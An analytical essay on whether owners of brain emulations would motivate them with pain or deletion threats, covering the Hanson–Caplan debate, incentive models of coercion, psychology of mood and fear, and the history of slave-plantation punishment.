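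When a worker's happiness rose by one standard deviation, sales rose by 18 to 24 per cent, or four to six a week. The published estimate is lower. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) puts the gain at about 12 per cent for each extra point on the five-point scale, which is nearly one standard deviation here. Happier workers got through more calls, kept closer to their schedules and sold to more of the people they spoke to, but they did not work longer or take fewer breaks. The gain was larger for upgrades and renewals, which take some persuasion, than for routine orders. It might therefore be larger for a lawyer who negotiates than for one who only drafts.

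In another call-centre study, *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (2024), Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues found the reverse, that better mood lowered the output of workers whose pay was mostly fixed. The effect was weaker for workers whose pay depended on performance. They too used the weather to isolate the effect of mood, along with the results of local sports teams. Bellet and colleagues, discussing an earlier draft, note that most of those workers did not sell anything, and that the draft measured output by the number and length of calls. A cheerful worker who chats for longer does worse on that measure, even if the customer is better served. Together, the two studies suggest that good mood helps some kinds of work and slows others.

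A gain of 12 per cent would matter a great deal in Hanson's economy. If the lawyer's work is worth 110 and her hardware costs 100, better mood would add about 13 to her output, more than her whole margin of 10. A firm that ignored mood would lose to a competitor that improved it. But these studies compare ordinary good and bad moods, not the engineered states Bostrom has in mind. British Telecom also did not need a cheerful workforce to sell its products. Sales across all the workers averaged about 25 a week, though the most common answer to the survey was the saddest face.

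### Thinking under threat of shock

In experiments on fear, volunteers usually do a mental task while alternating between periods when they are safe and periods when they may get an electric shock at any moment, however well they do. Katherine Vytal and colleagues (2012) showed people a series of letters and asked whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places earlier. The threat of shock made people worse at the two easier versions but not at the hardest, which also seemed to take up so much attention that people became less anxious.

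Fear can also help people hold back a response. Oliver Robinson and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to press a key for most of the symbols they saw but not for a rare one. People made fewer mistaken presses when they were under threat. Grant Shields and colleagues (2016) found similarly mixed effects when they pooled 51 experiments on sudden stress, most of which used stressors such as public speaking or icy water rather than shocks. Stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between tasks by about 0.3, but it improved the ability to hold back a response by about 0.3. A loss of 0.2 would take someone from outscoring half of an unstressed group to outscoring about 42 per cent of it.

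A frightened em might thus make a slightly better security guard and a slightly worse lawyer. The effects are too small to show that fear would ruin skilled work, and people in these experiments are afraid for minutes rather than years. The volunteers also could not avoid the shocks by doing better, whereas a worker can usually avoid punishment that way.

Robert Yerkes and John Dodson (1908) did tie shocks to performance, though in mice. Each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, and got a shock if it entered the black one. Mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but a milder shock worked better than a strong one when the difference was hard to see. There were only a few mice at each level of shock, but the result fits the human findings. Pain can strongly motivate simple work, but it does less for work that needs careful judgement.

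### Starting each day rested

Emulations could avoid one kind of suffering that all hard-working humans face. Hanson cites research, quoted in *Book Review*, that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. If the lawyer works for W minutes and rests for B, she recovers fully when

0.1 × W = 1 × B

so B is a tenth of W. After an hour's work she has lost 6 per cent and needs six minutes to recover. Breaks then take up 6 minutes in every 66, or about 9 per cent of her time, which Hanson rounds to a tenth of the day. In a twelve-hour day she would rest for about 65 minutes, and her performance while working would average 97 per cent of its best.

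A firm could avoid even those breaks. It could save the lawyer's mind when she is fresh, run a copy for an hour, end it and start another from the saved state. The same hardware would do a tenth more work. But the new copy would remember nothing of the last hour, and if reading her predecessor's notes took her more than six minutes, the firm would get more work done by letting the first copy rest. This is one reason Hanson expects firms to divide much of their work into tasks of about an hour.

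Eliminating sleep would save much more, because an em who sleeps eight hours a day spends a third of her hardware time asleep. Alexander imagines a surgeon who does five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. She sleeps well once, and the hospital saves a copy of her that morning. Whenever a copy tires, it finishes its operation and ends, and a rested copy does the next one, so no copy ever works while exhausted. This would not suit a lawyer six months into a difficult negotiation, because the memories that make her useful come with the fatigue.

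She could have a holiday instead. Alexander suggests running an em a thousand times faster during its holiday, so that a week off takes about ten minutes of office time. Her clients would hardly have to wait, though the hardware would cost as much as for a holiday at normal speed, because the cost of running an em rises with its speed.

An employer could preserve a cheerful mood in the same way. If Rayo and Becker are right, the pleasure of good news fades because the brain resets its benchmark. A copy saved on the morning of the good news and ended that evening would stop running before the pleasure faded. Copying could therefore produce more happiness than any human worker could sustain. It would preserve fear just as well, because a copy saved an hour after a terrible threat and ended that day would not have time to get used to it.

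### Choosing people who enjoy the work

Firms could choose which people to copy without any new neuroscience, and choosing only for performance would tend to give them fairly contented workers. Timothy Judge and colleagues (2001) combined several hundred studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.30 between job satisfaction and job performance. If a firm tested 1,000 people and copied only the best performer, that person would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in performance. With that correlation, her expected satisfaction would be about one standard deviation above the mean, higher than that of roughly 83 per cent of the people tested.

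The link between satisfaction and good work would serve this purpose whichever caused the other, as long as it survived copying, which it might not. If good workers are satisfied because they do better than their colleagues, the lawyer would lose that satisfaction once all her colleagues were copies of her.

Selection also does not favour the comforts that are supposed to make ems content. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 18*, one participant argued that ems who cared about luxurious surroundings would be replaced by ems who did not, and who gave all their attention to the job. Another answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, but it shows only that comfort would survive where it did not interfere with work. The studies of mood provide a better argument, since they suggest that employers might gain by making workers comfortable.

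### Who holds the switch

Adjusting the brain could produce either much more happiness or much less. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them press a lever to switch on the current. With the electrode in certain places, some rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and in later experiments some chose the lever over food until they starved. Stimulating an em this way would require only a change to its program, not surgery.

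Alexander thinks that if ems controlled their own reward centres, nobody would need to worry about their leisure. If employers had that control, he thinks the ems would be worse off than slaves. He adds that employers could also give ems a simulated stimulant that acted only on the parts of the brain that control attention, and raise the dose if an em's mind wandered from her contract to philosophy.

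In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson defends breaks by saying that their benefit does not depend much on motivation. If so, making an em want to go on would not remove her need to rest, although the firm could still replace a tired copy with a fresh one. A reader of the same post added that if a modified em did the same work with only 10 per cent less processing, her copies could take over a whole industry. Researchers would therefore have a strong motive to look for such changes, whether or not they were pleasant for the ems.

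A happy version of Alexander's scenario is possible. An employer who could make the lawyer enjoy drafting as much as music would have little need to hurt her, and a hedonist would have little objection, even if others disliked the idea of engineering her tastes. But motivation can increase without any increase in enjoyment. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that left about 70 per cent more dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal, between their neurons. The mice ran more directly towards a sweet reward than normal mice did, paused less and were harder to distract, but their faces showed no more sign of pleasure when they tasted sugar. An em altered in the same way might work intently all day without enjoying it any more than before, and her employer would see only that she had drafted more contracts.

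## When an employer would gain by using pain or the threat of death

Until engineers can make the lawyer work hard by adjusting her brain, her employer has to give her a reason to work hard, and inflicting pain might cost him less than paying her. Hanson and Caplan argued about this on their blogs in June and July 2016. Economists who study slavery had already modeled when inflicting pain is profitable, and their models support each man on some points.

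### The exchange of June and July 2016

Hanson points out in his book that employers today almost never hurt their workers, and infers that pain is not very useful as a motivator in advanced industrial jobs. In his review for Econlib, Caplan gave a simpler explanation, that free workers would quit. He is right that the rarity of pain proves little, because employers would avoid using it if it didn't motivate workers, but also if it motivated them well and drove them away.

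Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with pain, and asked, "Who thinks torture would make them more productive overall in the long run?" Caplan replied that he did, provided they could not quit, and pointed again to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't. The research on motivation that Hanson relied on studies people who are free to quit.

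Caplan also had to explain why slave owners, who were free to use pain, often offered rewards as well. His answer was ignorance. An owner who does not know what each slave can do may set the quota too high, and one who threatens to execute everybody below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine tenths of his workforce. Most ems would be copies of a few people, so their owners would know much more about them. (The example needs a fixed quota, since nine tenths of almost any workforce falls below its own 90th percentile. But an owner who learned that the lawyer could draft ten contracts a day could demand ten from every copy.)

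They also disagreed about the ems' characters. Caplan expected owners to copy "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a reply of 16 June, which Hanson reproduced in *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan said that at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong if he was right about this and owners treated the copies as slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan lowered the figure to 80 per cent and added that ems would own nothing. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same remarks and asked for evidence that robot-like workers or tortured slaves are the most productive in modern jobs.

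Caplan referred Hanson to the economics of slavery. Hanson read some of it and summarised it on Overcoming Bias. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (3 July 2016), the economist Bradley Hansen criticised the summary as too quick and in places wrong. In it, Hanson distinguishes kinds of slavery by how much the owner controls. Some owners dictate every action and threaten pain constantly. Others let the slave decide many details, seldom hurt her and let her keep some earnings. A third group let her choose her own job and only collect a debt. Hanson accepts that constant threats would probably be most efficient for a few em jobs. But he thinks most jobs would be too complex for that, and that an owner could do about as well by collecting a debt from a free worker.

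In mid-July Caplan argued his case in five steps. First, most people, and therefore the law, would not regard ems as human. Second, humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. Third, law and morality aside, the only reason not to enslave a worker is ignorance of her abilities. Fourth, copying removes that ignorance. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieve, and threaten all later copies with horrible pain if they achieve less. Fifth, owners would not lose this control later, because they would have bred the ems to be docile, and treating them kindly would cost more as the em economy grew.

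In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This makes it less likely that the em era would begin with slavery, but it has little bearing on what would happen once somebody had a stolen copy or attitudes changed. Hanson thought the core of the dispute was whether tortured workers would outcompete others on productivity, which he discussed in his next post.

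### The oarsman and his boss

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson imagines a boss who wants effort from the men rowing a galley. If he can watch each man, he can whip or fine the idle ones. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody, and a man who rows hard may suffer because his neighbour doesn't. If he knows only the ship's arrival time, wind and luck affect it so much that rowing hard barely changes a man's chance of being whipped.

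Monitoring noise is the element of chance in the results an employer sees. Hanson stresses that it weakens any incentive, cash as much as pain. The employer could put overseers closer to the rowers to reduce this noise, but would then need a way to check the overseers' work.

A boss may also not know how hard each man can row. To avoid punishing men for failing to row harder than they can, he has to leave most of them some slack. Economists call this an information rent, the extra reward or slack a worker gets because he knows something the employer can't see. A ship's captain who knows about the weather, the pirates and the cargo gets a larger one, because the owner wants him to act on what he knows.

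Angry workers also look for hidden ways to sabotage their employer, and they find more of them in more complex jobs. Miserable workers depress their colleagues and customers, and the threat of pain makes it harder to think clearly. Hanson argues that modern jobs have become more complex in all these respects, and that this is largely why employers have replaced harsh rules with good treatment.

He replies to Caplan's fourth step that copying removes only one source of rent. An owner with thousands of copied lawyers knows their permanent abilities very well. But copies differ once they have had different training and clients, and in complex jobs most rents come from the details of the work, not from talent. For example, the owner could know exactly how good a lawyer is without knowing whether she read every page of a particular contract.

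### A model with numbers

Both men are arguing about the size of costs, and a small model shows which sizes matter. Suppose that a year of real effort, compared with coasting, is as bad for the lawyer as losing 10 in pay. Her employer covers her hardware in any case and sees only whether the year's results are good. They are good 90 per cent of the time if she works and 60 per cent if she coasts. He gives her a reward worth R to her after a good year and a punishment worth P after a bad one. She works if

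0.9R − 0.1P − 10 ≥ 0.6R − 0.4P

which simplifies to

R + P ≥ 10 / 0.3

Reward and punishment must therefore differ by at least 33. The employer can make up the 33 from either, or from a mixture.

If he uses only rewards, he pays 33 in nine years out of ten, or 30 a year on average. The effort makes the lawyer 10 worse off, so she ends up 20 better off than if she had coasted with no reward or punishment, and this 20 is her information rent. If he uses only punishment, he pays no bonuses, but one year in ten he hurts a lawyer who did her best. Counting both the effort and the pain, she is 13 worse off than if she had coasted unpunished. Switching from rewards to punishment therefore saves him 30 a year but leaves her 33 worse off.

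He can't spare her in those unlucky years, because a lawyer who had coasted would also plead bad luck. Xu Lee (2019) works out a general version of this model in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, and points out that punishing somebody usually burdens the punisher too, so a parent who can't face the trouble soon finds that threats stop working. An employer of ems would hardly have this problem, because hardware that rents for 100 a year costs about 0.01 an hour, and an hour of pain needs no more than that. He might not need to punish often, either. A reader of Hanson's summary suggested raising one em under harsh punishment, then copying her and only pretending that the punishments would continue.

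### What each argument changes

Caplan's point about copying matters if the employer is unsure how much money would make up for the lawyer's effort. Suppose the amount is either 10 or 15. To be certain that she works, he needs a gap of 15/0.3, or 50, and an average bonus of 45. If tests on a few dozen copies show that the true figure is 10, the average bonus falls by a third, to 30. Further testing can't remove the remaining 30, because results depend partly on luck.

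Hanson's noise is the luck itself. The table varies it, keeping the cost of effort at 10.

| Good results if she works | Good results if she coasts | Gap needed | Average bonus, using only rewards | Average punishment of a diligent worker, using only punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 50% | 20% | 33 | 17 | 17 |

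When coasting succeeds 85 per cent of the time, an employer can barely detect effort, and the gap rises to 200. Few employers could afford the average bonus of 180, which is more than the lawyer's hardware costs, but a threat worth 200 costs almost nothing to make. Noise therefore makes pain more tempting until the gap exceeds the worst thing an employer can do, and that limit is very high for someone who controls an em's every sensation.

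The last row supports Hanson better. There, even a hard-working lawyer gets bad results half the time, as she might if she took on difficult lawsuits. Rewards cost the employer less because he pays them less often, while punishment falls on a diligent worker every other year on average. Xu Lee's general result is that punishment suits work whose outcome closely reflects effort, which tends to be less skilled work. In the first row, the outcome reflects effort perfectly, so a lawyer who works is never punished and does 10 units of effort without any reward.

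Sabotage and stress support Hanson's case more than noise does. Suppose fear cuts the lawyer's good years from 90 to 80 per cent, while a frightened coaster still succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The gap needed rises to 50, which is still feasible. The employer saves 30 in bonuses by frightening her, but loses a tenth of the difference in value between a good year and a bad one, so paying is better for him if that difference is above 300. A flawed contract can cost a client far more than a year of the lawyer's hardware, so 300 is not unreasonably high. Hidden sabotage that cost him more than 30 a year would also make paying the better choice.

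The experiments on fear lasted only minutes, so it is uncertain whether years of fear would spoil one result in ten. On these numbers, though, Hanson's argument holds even if pain makes skilled work only modestly worse, as long as mistakes are expensive.

Caplan expects ems to be robot-like, but adding this to the model weakens his own case. Ghatak and Wahhaj, in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, analyse firms that can spend money both on bonuses and on making workers dislike falling short. If the lawyer would feel guilty about coasting, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 6, she needs only 4 more to make her work, and the gap falls from 33 to 13. If the guilt is as bad as losing 10, she needs no incentive. The humbler and more devoted the ems are, the less anyone gains by torturing them. A reader of the oarsman post similarly asked why an owner would torture ems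 when he could copy whichever ones already did best.

Caplan could reply that owners lose little by threatening even devoted workers, in case their devotion fails. Hanson doubts that owners would want such workers anyway. He compares docility to shortness, which helps people fit into small tunnels but isn't an advantage overall, and he says that jobs requiring initiative or persuasion reward people who sometimes argue back. He also found that psychologists group docility with traits linked to neuroticism, and that neurotic people tend to be less productive.

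### Workers with nowhere better to go

Everything so far assumes that the lawyer stays. A captive worker cannot quit, so her employer need not match any outside offer. But the freedom to quit is worth only as much as the best alternative. The next table, calculated from Xu Lee's formulas, shows the cheapest contract that a lawyer will accept if her results are good 90 per cent of the time when she makes an effort and 60 per cent when she does not. An alternative worth zero is as good for her as making no effort while her hardware is paid for and she is neither rewarded nor punished.

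| Value of her best alternative | Reward after a good year | Punishment after a bad year | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 23 | 10 | 21 |
| 0 | 13 | 20 | 12 |
| −10 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| −13 or lower | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The employer would prefer to use only punishment. He would do so even if a unit of punishment cost him several times as much as a unit of reward, because he has to pay rewards nine times as often. A lawyer with good offers elsewhere forces him to use rewards instead, and Caplan is right about her. But suppose her only other offer is a job that pays exactly her hardware costs and takes full effort, which is worth −10 to her. Even if nobody forced her, she would accept a contract that gave her 3 in a good year and hurt her badly in a bad one.

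Michael Suk-Young Chwe reached the same conclusion about human workers. In *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990), he uses a model to argue that threatening pain can be rational for employers, and that they use it on workers who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives. He also uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. On this reasoning, it would matter that children had few other places to go.

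This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because his ems have bad alternatives almost by definition. The right to quit a job would protect them more than the right to refuse one. The lawyer who signed the harsh contract would want to leave as soon as she saw the bad results, and if she could leave before anyone punished her, the threat would have no force. But an employer who holds the only running copy of her, and the machine it runs on, can stop her from leaving.

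Stefano Fenoaltea's theory limits the kinds of work in which an employer would want to use pain. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) weighs supervision and pain against ordinary rewards. It distinguishes work that mostly takes effort, such as digging, from work that mostly takes care, such as looking after a vineyard. Pain gets more effort out of people, but it also makes them anxious and resentful, which is ruinous in a job that depends on attention. Fenoaltea uses this to explain how owners treated slaves in mines, farms, workshops and households, and which slaves they freed. His theory corresponds to the version of the model in which the lawyer loses a tenth of her good years to fear. She would be fairly safe because drafting contracts takes care. An employer would have more reason to use pain on an em who sorted documents against a clock, since anyone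 can count the output.

### Making the alternatives worse

Chwe takes the worker's alternatives as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, object that coercion is mostly a matter of making them worse. In their model the employer buys a quantity g of "guns", which covers guards, confiscated papers and friendly judges as well as weapons. A worker who refuses his offer gets her outside option minus g. He chooses the amount for which

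ηχ′(g) = a

The left side is the cost of one more unit of coercion, and η is high when law or technology makes coercion difficult. On the right, a is the chance that the worker succeeds, which depends on her effort.

The table of contracts shows why. Each time the lawyer's alternative gets worse by 1, her reward falls by 1, and since the employer pays it nine years in ten, he saves 0.9 a year on average. If he had settled for less effort and she succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, he would save 0.6. An employer therefore gains more from coercion when he wants more effort, and coercion also makes that effort cheaper. It follows that workers with worse alternatives are coerced more and work harder. A captive worker is also better off with an inefficient master, because a productive one has more to gain from her effort. A market in slaves makes slaves worse off, since it moves them to the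 most productive owners.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coercion always harms workers more than it benefits employers, and that when it is cheap enough, people work harder than their output is worth. Coercing an em could be very cheap, because whoever holds her file and hardware needs no guards. The cost of coercion, η, would then depend almost entirely on the law.

However, they suggest that workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to a coercive employer, which may be why coercion is rarer in skilled work. Copying avoids part of this problem, because the lawyer learned her trade as a free human, when she had no reason to hide her talent. Once copied, she would have a reason to hide from an owner how much she had learned since.

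### Whether slavery pays at subsistence wages

Hanson also argued against widespread slavery in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, saying that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence and that high wages attracted slavers. The idea goes back to the economist Evsey Domar, who argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce. An owner gains the difference between what a free worker would earn and what it costs to keep a slave alive. If free lawyers earn 110 a year and hardware costs 100, the owner gains 10. If they earn 100.1, the owner gains 0.1, and a reader of Hanson's summary pointed out that the slightest spending on surveillance would use that up.

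Domar also recognised that scarce labour is not enough to produce slavery. *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* explains that masters need a state that catches runaways and puts down revolts, and a state that responds to workers' demands will not do either.

But the argument is only about what an owner saves on pay, and it assumes the amount of work is fixed. In the model, an employer who can't see how hard free lawyers work has to pay an average bonus of 30 on top of 100 for the hardware, or 130 a year. An owner who uses punishment gets the same effort for 100. More copies competing for the job would not close this gap. A newcomer could offer to work for a flat 100, but the employer would turn her down because without a bonus she would put in little effort. Wages in such jobs would therefore stay above subsistence however many lawyers there were, and owners would still be tempted to use pain.

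The reader who worried about surveillance saw part of this. He added that when margins are that thin, the cost of pay hardly matters, and whichever kind of labour produces better output, free or unfree, will win. That brings the question back to noise, care and sabotage, where Hanson's argument is stronger.

Free employers could also cut the bonus. It is large because a poor lawyer can't pay a fine, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that their results depend on this. But her copy clan might be able to pay one. If the clan took a flat payment of 13 a year and gave back 33 after each bad year, the employer's average cost would fall to 10, just enough to make up for her effort. A large clan could cover the fines in unlucky years. If the lawyer cared about the clan's money as if it were her own, the owner's advantage over a free employer would shrink from 30 to 10.

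Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that abundant labour can either reduce or increase coercion. It makes output cheaper, so effort is worth less and coercion falls, as Domar would expect. But it also worsens workers' alternatives, which raises coercion. The net effect depends on whether the value of a worker's output or the value of her alternatives falls further.

They use this to explain a puzzle about serfdom. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death made labour scarce, but when population fell in eastern Europe, lords tightened their control. Western demand kept grain prices high there, and serfs had few towns to run to. For an em, the equivalent of a town is a landlord who will rent hardware to a runaway without asking questions. Abundance may protect her, as Hanson expects, if there are many such landlords, but it won't if there are none.

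An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), includes another effect, which is that employers invest more in coercion when workers are plentiful if they have to build the means of coercion before they know whether they will find workers. Software for punishing ems fits this case closely, since a firm could write it once and run it on a million of them.

### How often an owner could look

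Caplan assumes that owners would have excellent information. A reader, Peter McCluskey, replied in August 2016 that this is plausible only if tasks stay much the same for long periods of the ems' time. If a human owner checks on his workers once a day, an ordinary em running at a thousand times human speed goes a little under three of her years between checks. McCluskey compares her to a sailor on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, where slavery did not work well. The fastest managers might do thousands of years' work between inspections, and he thinks a firm under close human control would lose to one whose managers could use their own judgement.

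This is a good objection to direct control by humans. An owner could instead use em overseers, who run as fast as the workers. But an overseer needs hardware too. If she costs 100 a year and watches ten lawyers, she adds 10 to the cost of each, which leaves 20 of the 30 that punishment saves. Somebody also has to make the overseer work, and the human can observe as little of her work as of the lawyers'. McCluskey expects em managers to sympathise with the ems under them, as human managers do. However, some human overseers have been brutal, and an owner could choose to copy a person like that for the job.

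Ordinary software might monitor workers at lower cost. It could count documents or keystrokes continuously, but it would need something close to a lawyer's ability to judge whether a contract was any good, and on Hanson's assumptions such software doesn't exist when ems arrive. This monitoring would therefore reach routine work first, where results already depend closely on effort and threats work best.

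### Threatening to delete someone who expects to end

In Caplan's scenario, an owner gives his test copies life-or-death reasons to excel. But if Hanson is right, most workers would be short-lived copies who think of ending as forgetting. Hanson told io9 that employers would save a great deal by using them, because a copy who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as one who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen.

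Workers who think of ending that way are very hard to frighten with deletion. Suppose the lawyer minds the end of a day's copy about as much as losing 1 in pay. An employer who deletes her copies after bad results and keeps them after good ones creates a gap of only 1 between her outcomes, but he needs a gap of 33. If the copy will end at six whatever the result, he creates no gap. He can't motivate her by offering survival either, since she puts so little value on it.

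The employer could threaten the original lawyer or her whole clan, and a copy who cared about them might take that seriously. But all his lawyers are copies of her. If he destroys her permanently, he loses his workforce, and if he keeps a backup to restore her from, the threat is much weaker.

An employer could also hire only ems who are terrified of ending. They would not agree to stop after eight hours, so he would have to keep them running through their rest or end them against their will and face their resistance every evening. Keeping them running would triple the hardware cost of each hour of work, so he would spend 300 instead of 100 to avoid paying bonuses of 30. He could afford to rely on fear of death only in jobs that need long-lived workers anyway, such as a negotiation that lasts for months. Free ems in those jobs might be afraid too, without any threat from an employer. A lawyer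 with five weeks' savings, for example, may lose her hardware soon after she loses her position.

Pain doesn't depend on what an em believes about survival. A copy who is calm about being deleted at six o'clock can still dread pain she might suffer at five, even if nobody will remember it afterwards. Her employer needs no new neuroscience to hurt her, because she has kept the capacity for pain. If an owner's workers don't mind deletion and he still wants to rule them by fear, he would have to threaten them with pain.

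## How slave owners in the American South and Rome used punishment and reward

Slave owners had the power over their workers that Caplan expects the owners of ems to have. They could inflict pain, the workers could not quit, and some owners kept careful accounts of how much work they got. Hanson thinks this history supports his view, because owners tended to use less pain when the work was complex.

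### Four ways to own a worker

Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three rights that an owner can keep or give up separately. He describes four arrangements in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias.

| Arrangement | What the owner controls | What the worker keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Every action, with frequent threats of pain | Almost nothing | Rowing a galley, mining silver, picking cotton |
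| Mixed control | The job, with pain only rarely | Many details of the work, and some income or status | Household service |
| Debt | The size of the payment | Her choice of job and home, and whatever she earns beyond the payment | Many slaves in Southern cities |
| Ransom | The price of release | Her freedom, often with a debt to whoever paid | A slave whose family buys her out |

He concedes that plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain, even though the threat made them worse off. His optimism about ems therefore depends on whether their jobs would be complex and whether some owners were milder because their slaves did complex work.

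The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected several of Hanson's facts. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but Hansen pointed out that they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and 57 per cent in South Carolina. According to a reply in the comments on Overcoming Bias, 10 per cent was the figure for the whole United States. Hanson had argued that no ancient society came near Caplan's forecast, in which every em is a slave, but South Carolina came much nearer than the 10 per cent figure suggests. Past shares are a poor guide to ems anyway, because owners historically got most of their slaves through war, whereas Hanson points out that copies of one enslaved em could fill every job that suited slavery.

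Hanson also asked why American owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. He thought that either credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replied that historians have found well-developed credit markets, which planters used to buy slaves. This only slightly weakens the credit-market explanation, because slaves had no legal right to own property or make contracts, so banks could not lend to them.

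They also disagreed about how many children of enslaved women had white fathers. Hanson estimated 1 to 2 per cent. Hansen cited Stephen Crawford, who found that as many as 10 per cent of former slaves reported a white father when the interviewer was black. Either figure is evidence of a harm that Hanson's argument leaves out, because owners did not need a business reason to rape the women they owned. Similarly, an owner who enjoyed hurting ems would not stop just because it made them worse at their work.

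### The whippings in Barrow's diary

Few slave owners recorded how often they physically punished their slaves. Jonathan Pritchett observes in Murray's *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015) that Bennet Barrow, a cotton planter in Louisiana, was the exception, and that historians have used his record to support opposite conclusions. Barrow's diary for 1840 and 1841 lists 160 whippings.

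Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used the diary in their book *Time on the Cross* (1974), which argued that slaves worked hard largely because owners rewarded them. They calculated an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. The historian Herbert Gutman objected that they had the wrong number of workers. As San José State University explains in a summary of his criticism, they had used an inventory from Barrow's death in 1854, when he owned 200 people, of whom about 120 worked. The 1840 census found only 129 people on the plantation. If the same proportion of them worked, there were about 77 workers, and the rate was

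160 / (2 × 77.4) = 1.03

Gutman also thought the average was the wrong measure. He looked instead at how often Barrow whipped anyone, which was once every 4.56 days, according to Weiss's *Time on the Cross*, a review essay named after the book. A field hand who was whipped once a year could have seen or heard 80 whippings in that time. Barrow whipped most of his field workers, 60 out of 77, according to Macmillan's *How Often Were Slaves Whipped?*, a textbook exercise.

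Even a very low rate of whipping would not show that pain was unimportant. An owner might seldom whip anyone because he was mild, or because the threat of whipping was enough to make slaves obey.

The extracts in Watkins's *The Diary of Bennet H. Barrow, Louisiana Slaveowner* suggest that Barrow was terrifying. He whipped eight or ten people in one day for picking too little. On another evening he whipped every hand in the field, starting with the driver, an enslaved foreman. He shot one man in the thigh for trying to run away, and planned to exhibit another at Christmas on a scaffold, wearing a red flannel cap. In one entry he hit his driver, "not knowing who had done bad work", which is the same position the boss of Hanson's galley is in.

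The whipping did not obviously improve the picking. One year Barrow complained that his field hands were picking worse than they had for several years, with a lot of leaf and dirt in the cotton, and he intended to whip them for it. He noted that the people who picked least usually also picked the dirtiest cotton, which is not what one would expect if frightened pickers were grabbing leaves to make up the weight.

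Barrow also gave his slaves money. He paid out more than $500 at Christmas in 1838 and $700 in 1840, or about $5 for each person he owned. According to The New York Review of Books, Fogel and Engerman thought owners relied on a system of rewards that included prizes, extra holidays, year-end bonuses and promotion to artisan or driver. Gutman saw nothing systematic in Barrow's presents. They depended on Barrow's finances, so they gave slaves little reason to pick faster. In 1842 Barrow wrote that times were too hard to give anything beyond food and drink, and his diary mentions no Christmas celebration for the next two years.

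Fogel and Engerman argued that slave owners kept using the whip because it was cheap. Hunger and jail cost a slave owner more than they cost a Northern employer, because the owner still had to support a worker who was locked up or too weak to work. An em's owner would have the same reason to prefer pain. If he suspended an em lawyer, he would lose her work, but a minute of pain would barely interrupt it.

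The economist Richard Sutch tried to reproduce the book's findings on how slaves lived, and found so many errors that he called the book a failure. Its claim that slave farms were efficient compared with free ones has held up better. In a 1995 survey cited by Weiss, only 28 per cent of economists and 35 per cent of historians rejected it. Owners could clearly get a great deal of work out of captive people, but Barrow's diary is too slight a record to establish how much of that work was due to whipping.

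### Whether torture or better seed raised cotton picking

Cotton picking is a better test, because many planters weighed what each person picked every day. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) collects such records from 142 plantations and estimates that the average picker gathered 28 pounds a day in 1801 and 114 pounds in 1862. Pickers still worked entirely by hand, so either the cotton had become easier to pick or people were picking it faster.

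In *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (2016), the historian Edward Baptist argues that slaves were picking cotton faster because owners had become better at torturing them. He describes the experience of Charles Ball, whom a trader took from Maryland to a South Carolina cotton plantation in 1805. When the slaves hoed, the fastest man had to lead and the rest had to keep up, so the overseer could see at once who had fallen behind. At harvest, according to Baptist, owners set each picker a minimum weight of cotton, whipped those who missed it, and raised it for those who exceeded it.

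Olmstead and Rhode attribute faster picking mostly to new varieties of cotton, many of them bred from Mexican plants, which were easier to pick. They point out that picking rates hardly changed on the coast, where planters also had whips but grew a different species, Sea Island cotton. Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, replied that coastal planters used a different labour system, with fixed daily tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the seed from the effect of force.

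Readers of his reply answered that picking of ordinary upland cotton also rose by about 1.5 per cent a year in the older Southern states, compared with 2.1 per cent further west. This doesn't refute Baptist, because the plantation where Ball learned to fear the whip was in one of those older states. Sugar is harder for Baptist to explain. Pseudoerasmus (2014) notes in *Baptism by Blood Cotton* that output per worker on Caribbean sugar plantations grew little or not at all before 1800, even though the system was exceptionally harsh.

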